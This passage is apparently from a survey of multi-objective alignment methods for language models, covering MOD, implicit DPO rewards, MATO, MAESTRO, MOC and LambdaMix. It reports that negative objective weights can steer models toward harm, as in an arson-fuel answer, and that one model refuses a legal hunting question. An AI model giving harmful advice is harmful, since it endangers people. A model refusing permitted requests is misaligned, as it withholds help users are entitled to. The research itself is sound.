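On BeaverTails, they trained one model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, both from the reproduced Alpaca. MOD's front was generally better than that of parameter averaging and slightly worse than MODPO's. Li and colleagues, who started mainly from Llama 2, found MOD ahead of MODPO on both BeaverTails and HelpSteer. Neither comparison measured how far MOD's answers were from the reference model, so a higher reward could partly reflect a larger departure from it. MOD always picks the top token, so it doesn't define a distribution to measure.

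Shi and colleagues trained three models from Mistral-7B on HelpSteer and stopped early to see what happens when the models are not optimal. The table shows reward-model scores with equal weights. The last column also includes correctness and coherence.

| Model | Helpfulness | Complexity | Verbosity | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for helpfulness | 66.74 | 40.81 | 44.43 | 58.95 |
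| Trained for complexity | 65.54 | 40.96 | 44.86 | 58.47 |
| Trained for verbosity | 63.12 | 40.54 | 44.90 | 57.02 |
| Parameter averaging | 65.85 | 39.45 | 41.93 | 57.78 |
| MOD | 67.29 | 41.31 | 45.59 | 59.52 |

MOD beat each specialist on its own objective. A trade-off between three fully trained specialists wouldn't normally do that, so part of the gain probably comes from combining three partly trained models whose errors partly cancel. The margins are also small for a test on 200 prompts, and results from a single weighting can't show whether the weights steer the answers.

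The third experiment combined two 13-billion-parameter DPO models, one tuned for safety and one for general quality, with a 7-billion-parameter coding model trained only by supervised fine-tuning. With 75 percent of the weight on the coding model, the combination solved 45.12 percent of coding problems, compared with 41.68 percent for the coding model alone, and produced toxic output 0.58 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. With nearly equal weights, it solved only 21.95 percent of coding problems, fewer than any of the three models alone. These models don't share a reference model, so the derivation doesn't apply exactly. The combination then stays close to a blend of the different starting models, which may not be able to write working code.

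The weights can even be negative, as long as they add up to one. When Shi and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 2 and harmlessness −1, the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −11.96, and more extreme weights lowered it further. When asked how to burn down a house, the combined models recommended fuels. So someone can use a model trained to be harmless to steer another model towards harm, and a developer who lets users set the weights should restrict their range.

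### How accurate implicit rewards are

All this assumes that each DPO model is close to optimal for its objective. When that isn't so, Shi and colleagues bound how far the combined model falls short of the best attainable result. If every model's log-probability for every answer is within $L$ of the optimal value, and no model's KL divergence from the reference exceeds $C$, the shortfall is at most $2e^{C}L$, in units of $\beta$. But errors add up over an answer, so an error of 0.01 per token, always in the same direction, makes $L = 2$ for a 200-token answer. With $C = 1$ the bound is then about 11, which is too loose to be useful. The quality of implicit rewards therefore has to be tested by experiment, and Rafailov and colleagues named their behaviour on unfamiliar data as an open question in the original DPO paper.

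Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit reward models and DPO models on the same preference pairs and compared how often each ranked new pairs correctly. They used three language models with two to seven billion parameters, trained each on one of three datasets, and tested it on that dataset and five others. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two types were about equally accurate, with the explicit model doing better in 52 percent of comparisons. On the other datasets, the explicit model did better in over 90 percent. The DPO models' accuracy fell by 3 percent on average and by at most 7 percent.

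These seemingly small differences matter when a model learns from its own scores. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds of iterative DPO, in which a two-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote new answers and a scorer turned them into preference pairs. The model's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.09 to 13.86 percent when an explicit reward model scored the answers, but only to 11.13 percent when the DPO model's implicit reward was used.

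In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) look for the cause. They trained both types on six language models with one to eight billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Held-out pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
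| UltraFeedback (chat) | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | A different mathematics test | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Implicit rewards did worst relative to explicit ones when the subject was familiar but the wording was new. They did better when chat-trained models judged mathematics and code, so their weakness doesn't extend to all new data. Razin and colleagues also found a clear gap between the two on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, whereas Lin and colleagues found no gap on familiar data. The two groups used different models and training settings, and neither tested which of these explains the disagreement.

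Razin and colleagues ran a small experiment to isolate the effect of wording. They trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer answers that agree with a statement over answers that disagree, using four hand-written versions of each. Both types of model ranked these answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still always right, but the implicit models reversed the intended preference and were right only 2 percent of the time.

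The explanation lies in how one training step changes the score of an answer that is not in the data. An explicit reward model reads its score off a hidden representation $h$, the network's internal summary of the prompt and answer. If training updates only the final scoring layer, a step on the pair $(y_w, y_l)$ changes the reward of another answer $\bar y$ in proportion to

$$\big\langle h_{\bar y},\; h_{y_w} - h_{y_l} \big\rangle$$

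so the reward rises if $\bar y$ resembles the winner more than the loser. These representations capture meaning, so a paraphrase of the winner gains too. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Raising the probability of "Yes" at some point in an answer takes probability away from the alternatives at that point, including "Absolutely". A paraphrase of the winning answer can therefore lose reward, and a paraphrase of the losing answer can gain it.

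Some researchers had suspected a different cause, that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues found evidence against this using Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are hard to find but easy to check. The DPO model picked the correct route in 99.3 percent of test pairs, slightly more than the explicit model's 98.0 percent, but it never wrote a correct route itself.

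More recent results show the same pattern. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models handle diverse preferences, a DPO version of Llama 3.1 8B ranked 55.38 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 67.99 percent for a leading explicit reward model built on the same base. The two models were trained on different data, so not all of the gap is due to the type of reward.

Even unlimited data may not help if the model can't represent the true reward. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The model has one adjustable parameter, which can only make the first answer more likely by making the second less likely, or the reverse. If most of the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO makes the first more likely and therefore makes the second, the best of the three, less likely.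 Real language models have far more adjustable parameters, but a low-rank LoRA adapter has fewer than a fully trained model.

The sensitivity to wording is probably the most troublesome of these findings for MOD. At each token, every model scores text the other models helped to choose, so it often scores wording it would not have generated. Two models might also favour different wordings of the same meaning, and each lower the score of the other's wording. Before combining DPO models, a developer can check how often each one's implicit reward ranks held-out pairs correctly, then repeat the check after another model has reworded the answers.

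Implicit rewards compared well with GPT-4's scores in Zhang and colleagues' reward-augmented DPO, but the DPO model was scoring the answers it had trained on, where it should be most reliable.

### Choosing new training answers with implicit rewards

Li and colleagues use implicit rewards to resolve conflicts in preference data. When two answers to a prompt rank differently on two objectives, their method, SIPO, looks for a third answer that is better than both on every objective.

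1. The trainer trains one DPO model per objective.
2. MOD combines these models at several weightings and writes new answers to the prompt.
3. The combined models criticize each new answer and rewrite it.
4. The implicit rewards of the single-objective models, and of several parameter averages of them, score the results. An answer passes only if every score is higher than for both originals, and the one with the highest average wins.
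5. Each DPO model trains further on pairs in which the new answer beats each original.

The DPO models thus both write the candidates and act as the auxiliary reward models. On BeaverTails, SIPO raised helpfulness and harmlessness by an average of 2.1 and 3.0 points over the baselines. The filter in step 4 mattered more than the rewriting in step 3. Choosing rewritten answers at random instead of filtering them lowered the front further, and on HelpSteer it was below plain MOD at some weights. The implicit rewards therefore contained useful information about which answers were better.

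They were not accurate enough for the filter to work as intended. A separate explicit reward model scored the chosen answers on BeaverTails as much more harmless than the originals, but on average 0.4 lower on helpfulness than the originals that raters had found more helpful, even though the filter had rated every chosen answer higher. The scoring formula may be partly responsible. As published, it uses $\beta \log \pi_i$ and omits the reference model's log-probability, which an implicit reward has to subtract. This may be only a notation error, but if the code also omits it, the filter favours text to which the models assign high probability, which tends to include text they generated themselves.

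Li and colleagues tested only one round, with two objectives. More rounds would repeatedly train the models on answers they had selected themselves, and Lin and colleagues saw implicit rewards fall behind in that situation.

### Rewards from a prompt

MATO, the method of Luo and colleagues, uses rewards of the same form without any DPO training. For an objective with the written description $c_k$, such as "use concise language", the reward for a token is

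$$\hat R_k(y_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, c_k)}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The model prompted with a description of the objective replaces the DPO-trained model, and the same model without the description serves as the reference. Adding an objective then requires writing one sentence instead of doing a training run, but the quality of the reward is limited by how well the model interprets that sentence.

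MATO multiplies the resulting distributions as MOD does, together with one from a prompt that contains all the descriptions. It also adjusts the weights as the answer grows:

$$w_k \;\propto\; w_k^{\mathrm{init}}\, \exp\!\big(-\hat R_k / \tau\big)$$

where $\hat R_k$ is now the total reward so far on objective $k$, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the weights react. If two objectives start with equal weights and have totals of 2 and 1, then at $\tau = 1$ the weights become 0.27 and 0.73, which favours the objective that is behind. A final optimization step strengthens the combined effect before MATO samples the token.

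Luo and colleagues tested MATO on 945 questions, each requesting four qualities in the answer, and used GPT-4o as the judge. With Llama 3.1 8B, 73 percent of MATO's answers were at least acceptable on all four qualities, compared with 66 percent for plain prompting, which puts the four descriptions in the prompt. With Qwen3 8B, the figures were 75 and 70 percent. The product of distributions contributed little by itself. On a subset of the questions with a very small model, the product with fixed weights averaged 2.73 out of 5, while the full method averaged 2.99. The 2.73 is about the same as the 2.78 that plain prompting averaged on the full set.

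On helpfulness and humour, MATO's answers scored higher than those of MORLHF, Rewards-in-Context and MOD, but the trained methods had smoother Pareto fronts. MATO took 0.16 seconds per token, about three times as long as a single trained model.

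## MAESTRO: the same steering trained with explicit rewards

MO-ODPO and Rewards-in-Context avoid reinforcement learning but still need a scorer for every objective. A developer who already has those scorers could keep reinforcement learning and put the objective weights in the prompt. Lee, Cho and Park did this in October 2026 with MAESTRO, which trains one model on a weighted sum of explicit rewards, using different weights for each prompt. P-MORL, a baseline in the MO-ODPO experiments, works similarly. MAESTRO also changes which weights it trains on as the model improves.

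### How the training weights change

A MAESTRO prompt starts with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective. During training, the weights come from a Dirichlet distribution with a separate parameter $\alpha_i$ for each objective. The average weight on objective $i$ is $\alpha_i$ divided by the sum of all the parameters, and larger parameters keep the weights closer to their averages. The aim is a model that does well even under the least favourable distribution:

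$$\max_{\theta}\, \min_{\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\Big[\sum_i w_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big]$$

All the parameters start at 1, which makes every weighting equally likely. Training then alternates between updating the distribution and updating the model.

1. The model answers eight prompts with weights from the current distribution, and the reward models score the answers.
2. The trainer replaces each reward with a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how the answer compares with the others in the batch. The weighted sum of these numbers is the answer's result, $R_j$.
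3. Each parameter changes by a factor of $e^{-\eta g_i}$, where $g_i$ is the batch average of $(R_j - \bar R)(\log w_{j,i} - \mathbb{E}[\log w_i])$.
4. The model answers 64 prompts with weights from the new distribution, and PPO updates it using the original weighted rewards.

If answers written under a high weight on objective $i$ did better than the rest, $g_i$ is positive and $\alpha_i$ shrinks, so high weights on that objective become rarer. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $g_i = 0.5$, $\alpha_i$ falls by about 5 percent. Lee and colleagues keep every $\alpha_i$ between 0.001 and 100, which stops the distribution from collapsing onto a single weighting.

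The comparison within the batch prevents a reward with large units from controlling the distribution. Step 4 doesn't use this comparison, so unequal reward scales can still distort the trade-off the model learns. Lee and colleagues call the distribution's update a heuristic because it doesn't follow the exact gradient of the formula above.

### Why a fixed distribution can fail

The distribution of weightings used in training matters because a network has limited capacity and training time, so it can improve at common weightings by getting worse at rare ones. If it could give the best possible answers at every weighting, any distribution that covered them all would work. Suppose 90 percent of draws are one kind of weighting and 10 percent are another. A model that scores 1.0 on the common kind and 0.5 on the rare kind averages 0.95, while one that scores 1.2 and 0.3 averages 1.11. Training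 on the average therefore favors the second model, even though it gives much worse answers to users with the rare weightings.

How much the rare weights matter also depends on the pair of objectives, which is why the fixed distribution concentrated near the middle was the best of the three for harmlessness and helpfulness but the worst for humour and helpfulness. MAESTRO matched or beat all three fixed distributions on both pairs, with a much larger gain for humour and helpfulness.

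However, a low weighted reward doesn't always mean the model has much left to learn. Suppose the best attainable rewards lie on a quarter circle of radius 1. A perfect model then has a weighted reward of 1 when one objective gets all the weight, but only 0.71 when the weights are equal. MAESTRO would still favour equal weights, although more training there couldn't improve the model. Measuring the shortfall from the best attainable reward would avoid this, but the trainer would first have to estimate that reward at each weighting, for example with separate MORLHF runs.

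Lee and colleagues found much higher weighted rewards at the extremes than in the middle, and report that the distribution concentrated on the middle. This concentration makes sense for harmlessness and helpfulness. If it also happened for humour and helpfulness, MAESTRO's success there is harder to explain, since a fixed distribution concentrated on the middle was the worst choice. Starting from a uniform distribution may have let the model learn the extremes first, but this is untested.

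### Results on three datasets

All the models are Llama 2 7B with a trained LoRA adapter. For each measure, the table compares MAESTRO with the best of four baselines (rewarded soups, Bone Soups, Panacea and Rewards-in-Context). Results are averaged over five runs. The lowest weighted reward is the model's result at the weighting where it performs worst.

| Objectives | Measure | MAESTRO | Best baseline |
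|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness (BeaverTails) | Hypervolume | 10.590 | 9.475, Bone Soups |
| | Average weighted reward | 1.320 | 1.124, Bone Soups |
| | Lowest weighted reward | 0.760 | 0.407, Bone Soups |
| Humour and helpfulness (BeaverTails) | Hypervolume | 8.867 | 6.976, Bone Soups |
| | Average weighted reward | 1.505 | 1.232, Bone Soups |
| | Lowest weighted reward | 1.084 | 0.665, Bone Soups |
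| Summary quality and faithfulness (TL;DR) | Hypervolume | 1.478 | 1.470, Bone Soups |
| | Average weighted reward | 0.604 | 0.670, Panacea |
| | Lowest weighted reward | −0.282 | −0.184, Bone Soups |

MAESTRO's lead on BeaverTails is far larger than the variation between runs, but its lead in hypervolume on TL;DR is not, and other methods did better on the remaining two TL;DR measures. The two reward models for summaries ranked 43.6 percent of pairs in the same order, close to the 50 percent expected by chance, so the objectives conflicted little. When Lee and colleagues used a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO's answers were nearly the same at every weighting, and even separate MORLHF models differed only slightly.

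On Anthropic's dataset, MAESTRO again had the best front for harmlessness and helpfulness, but it was about level with Bone Soups for humour and helpfulness. Lee and colleagues left out Bone Soups' extrapolation step because the released code tuned it on data that overlapped with the training set, so both comparisons may understate Bone Soups' performance. The five-run comparison doesn't include MORLHF, but MAESTRO matched or exceeded it in the plotted fronts.

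Small public reward models supplied the rewards and graded the answers. MAESTRO stayed ahead under scorers that weren't used in training, but these were also reward models, and no people judged the answers. One sample, which asks what animals someone can hunt for fun, suggests why human judgment matters. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model lists deer, ducks and other game. At equal weights, it adds advice to check local laws and get a licence. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refuses to answer, although hunting these animals is legal in many places.

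Lee and colleagues also took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changed its prompt to ask for humour and helpfulness. Without further training, it covered most of a front, and the reverse change worked too. They conclude that the model learned to follow stated weights in general. But helpfulness is in both pairs, which makes the test easier than their conclusion suggests. The humour scorer also rewards brief, casual replies, while the prompt describes helpfulness as thorough and detailed, so part of the transfer may be a change in length. A stronger test would use two new objectives that don't depend on length.

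### Whether a model obeys its weights

Hypervolume measures the set of trade-offs a model can produce, but not whether each one appears at the right weights. A model that becomes less helpful whenever a user asks for more helpfulness has the same hypervolume as one that responds correctly, if both produce the same set of scores over the whole range of weights.

*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, published in May 2026, shows that this happens in practice. De las Heras Molins and colleagues trained agents to play three video games, each with three objectives. One agent received the weights as input, while another used ordinary PPO and never saw them. The second agent had the higher hypervolume in two of the games, with 1.33 against 0.37 in a team battle game and 1.17 against 1.02 in Snake, because its better overall play outweighed its lack of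 variety.

Two other common measures have related problems. Expected utility assigns each weighting the best result in the set, even if the agent produced that result under different weights. Cosine similarity compares the direction of the weights with the direction of the rewards, but it doesn't show which way the rewards deviate from the requested weights.

The paper proposes measuring each objective separately, using Spearman's rank correlation between the objective's weight and its score. The correlation is 1 if the score always rises with the weight, about 0 if there is no consistent relationship, and −1 if the score always falls. In Tetris, the agent with weights had correlations between 0.70 and 0.87 on all three objectives. In Snake, its correlation was 0.96 for avoiding death but −0.66 for eating the remains of other snakes, a reversal that an average over the objectives would have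 hidden.

However, a rank correlation does not measure the size of the change. A model whose helpfulness rose only from 5.00 to 5.01 over eleven weightings could have a correlation of 1, although no user would notice the difference. The correlation therefore needs to be read together with the range of scores.

A negative correlation doesn't always mean that training failed, either. Suppose the second objective's reward is always ten times the first's. If the first has weight $w$, the weighted sum is

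$$w\,r_1 + (1-w)\,10\,r_1 = (10 - 9w)\,r_1$$

Raising $w$ makes the total reward weaker relative to the KL penalty, so even an optimal model scores lower on the first objective. This might help explain why Tsoi and Dönmez saw helpfulness improve more at a helpfulness weight of 0.1 than at 0.8 when they paired it with correctness.

Lee and colleagues' average weighted reward avoids the problem with expected utility because it scores the answer the model gave at each weighting, but it still combines answer quality and how well the model follows the weighting in one number. They also warn that a small gap between the weightings with the highest and lowest rewards can mean that the model isn't adjusting its answers to the weighting.

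### Multi-Objective Control: a penalty for missing the weights

Multi-Objective Control (MOC), the method that He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, propose, makes obedience part of the training objective. It also puts the weights in the prompt and uses PPO, but adds a penalty when the average rewards differ too much from the weights:

$$c_1 \sum_i w_i\, r_i \;-\; c_2 \max\!\big(0,\; \mathrm{MSE}(\bar r, w) - 0.1\big)$$

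Here MSE is the mean squared error between the average rewards and the weights. At each step, an approximation of MGDA that takes little compute sets $c_1$ and $c_2$.

Oddly, the penalty pushes rewards down. He and colleagues rescale the rewards so that an average answer gets 1 on every objective, which is also the largest possible weight. For weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the penalty's targets are therefore 0.4 and 1.6 standard deviations below average, so it pushes the less important objective down harder. This should make the model more responsive to the weights, but partly by making answers worse on the objective the user cares less about. The first term pushes both rewards up, and judging by the results, its effect was usually stronger.

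He et al. trained Llama 2 7B on prompts from Anthropic's dataset, using a single 48-gigabyte GPU. For humour and helpfulness, MOC's hypervolume was 14.18, compared with 6.77 for MORLHF and 6.69 for Rewards-in-Context. The gap was much smaller for harmlessness and helpfulness, where MOC scored 10.22, MORLHF 9.05 and Rewards-in-Context 9.26. MOC had a slight advantage because it covered eleven weightings, while MORLHF covered only five.

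MOC's answers followed the order of the weights perfectly on both pairs, with a Kendall's tau (another rank correlation) of 1.00. MORLHF also scored 1.00 on its five weightings, and rewarded soups averaged 0.98. Of these methods, only Rewards-in-Context was clearly lower, at 0.85. MOC also kept perfect order at weights it hadn't trained on, but these all lay between weights it had trained on.

This is also one of the few comparisons between a reward-based conditioned model and MODPO, which Lee and colleagues didn't test. MODPO's hypervolume was only 3.75, but He and colleagues trained just one MODPO model, with equal weights. One model can't cover the area that a full set of MODPO models would, so the result is weak evidence about which method makes better trade-offs.

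### LambdaMix: one adapter per objective

Karouzos and Aletras take the weights out of the prompt altogether in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (2026). Their method, LambdaMix, trains one LoRA adapter per objective and mixes them using the user's weights:

$$W(w) = W_0 + s\sum_i w_i\, B_i A_i$$

where $W_0$ is a frozen layer of the original model and $s$ is a constant. This averages the products $B_i A_i$, not the two matrices separately. The same weights also combine the rewards. For each prompt, the mixed model writes eight answers, and the trainer standardizes each objective's rewards within that group before adding them up, so differences in scale matter less than in MAESTRO.

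Tsoi and Dönmez trained each MODPO adapter separately and then merged them. LambdaMix instead trains its adapters as mixtures, so they learn to work together. It follows a fixed schedule that starts with equal weights and gradually moves towards the extremes.

The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. Each range is the difference between the highest and lowest average scores over eleven weightings. A reversal is a step where an objective's weight rises but its score falls, and there are 20 steps in total.

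| Method | Hypervolume | Helpfulness range | Harmlessness range | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0.874 | 1.93 | 1.98 | 1 |
| LambdaMix trained only at equal weights | 0.820 | 0.12 | 0.17 | not given |
| Weights in the prompt | 0.776 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 5 |
| MOC, reimplemented | 0.710 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 10 |

The second row shows the same problem as the video games. A model trained only at equal weights hardly responds when the mixture changes, yet it has a higher hypervolume than the model with weights in its prompt. LambdaMix is stronger evidence because it scores better on both responsiveness and hypervolume. It also had the highest hypervolume on the two other Qwen models, but on Olmo 3 7B a method that routes between separately trained adapters reached 0.784 against LambdaMix's 0.763.

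The reversals are in average scores, and the scores of individual answers can still move in the opposite direction to the weights. On a question about manipulation techniques in marketing, LambdaMix's answers scored 10.6 for harmlessness with all the weight on harmlessness, 5.8 with equal weights and 7.8 with all the weight on helpfulness.

MOC's ten reversals in 20 steps are consistent with chance, whereas He and colleagues report perfect order. Karouzos and Aletras changed parts of MOC to fit their group-based training and used a different model and different prompts. The model with weights in its prompt also responded far less than MAESTRO did. Both trained on roughly 30,000 answers, but MAESTRO had a learning rate ten times higher, a larger adapter, and a prompt that described the objectives, while the prompts of Karouzos and Aletras gave only labels and numbers. Any of these differences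 could matter. As with the failed reproduction of MO-ODPO, a model that follows weights in its prompt in one setup may ignore them in another.

### Is it cheaper to avoid reinforcement learning?

In their original experiments, MODPO and Rewards-in-Context both took far less compute than separate MORLHF runs. MAESTRO changes this comparison, as the table shows in GPU hours for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails.

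| Method | GPU hours |
|---|---|
| MAESTRO, one run | 8.95 |
| Rewarded soups, two runs | 18.53 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.78 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.12 |
| Panacea | 20.37 |
| MORLHF, 11 runs | 101.94 |

MAESTRO puts the weights in the prompt, so it covers every weighting with about as much compute as one MORLHF run, though training still uses reinforcement learning.

The gap between MAESTRO and Rewards-in-Context is probably smaller than it looks in the table. The totals for MORLHF and rewarded soups are almost exact multiples of the same figure, which they would not be if each included a shared first stage. They therefore seem to omit the 20,000 steps of supervised training before reinforcement learning, and MAESTRO's total probably does too. The total for Rewards-in-Context presumably includes its own offline stage of the same length.

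MODPO is still likely to take less training time for a developer who needs only a few weightings. If it kept the 3.5-fold advantage over MORLHF that Zhou and colleagues measured on their safety task, one MODPO model would take about 2.6 hours here. Three models would then take slightly less time than one MAESTRO run, four would take more, and 11 would take about 29 hours. This estimate is rough because Zhou and colleagues used different hardware and settings.

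Avoiding reinforcement learning saves the most time when a single offline run also covers every weighting. HyperDPO completed such a run in 2.4 hours on a seven-billion-parameter model, though it averages labels instead of rewards. A method that avoids reinforcement learning but still generates new answers may save no time, since an epoch of MO-ODPO took longer than an epoch of reinforcement learning in Gupta and colleagues' experiments.

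LambdaMix also needed fewer generated answers, using 32,000 in one run compared with 160,000 for five separate models at fixed weights. None of these figures includes the work of building the reward models, which Lee and colleagues, He and colleagues, and Karouzos and Aletras largely avoided by using public ones. A developer with an unusual objective would have to collect labels and train a scorer, or write a rule, before using any of these methods.
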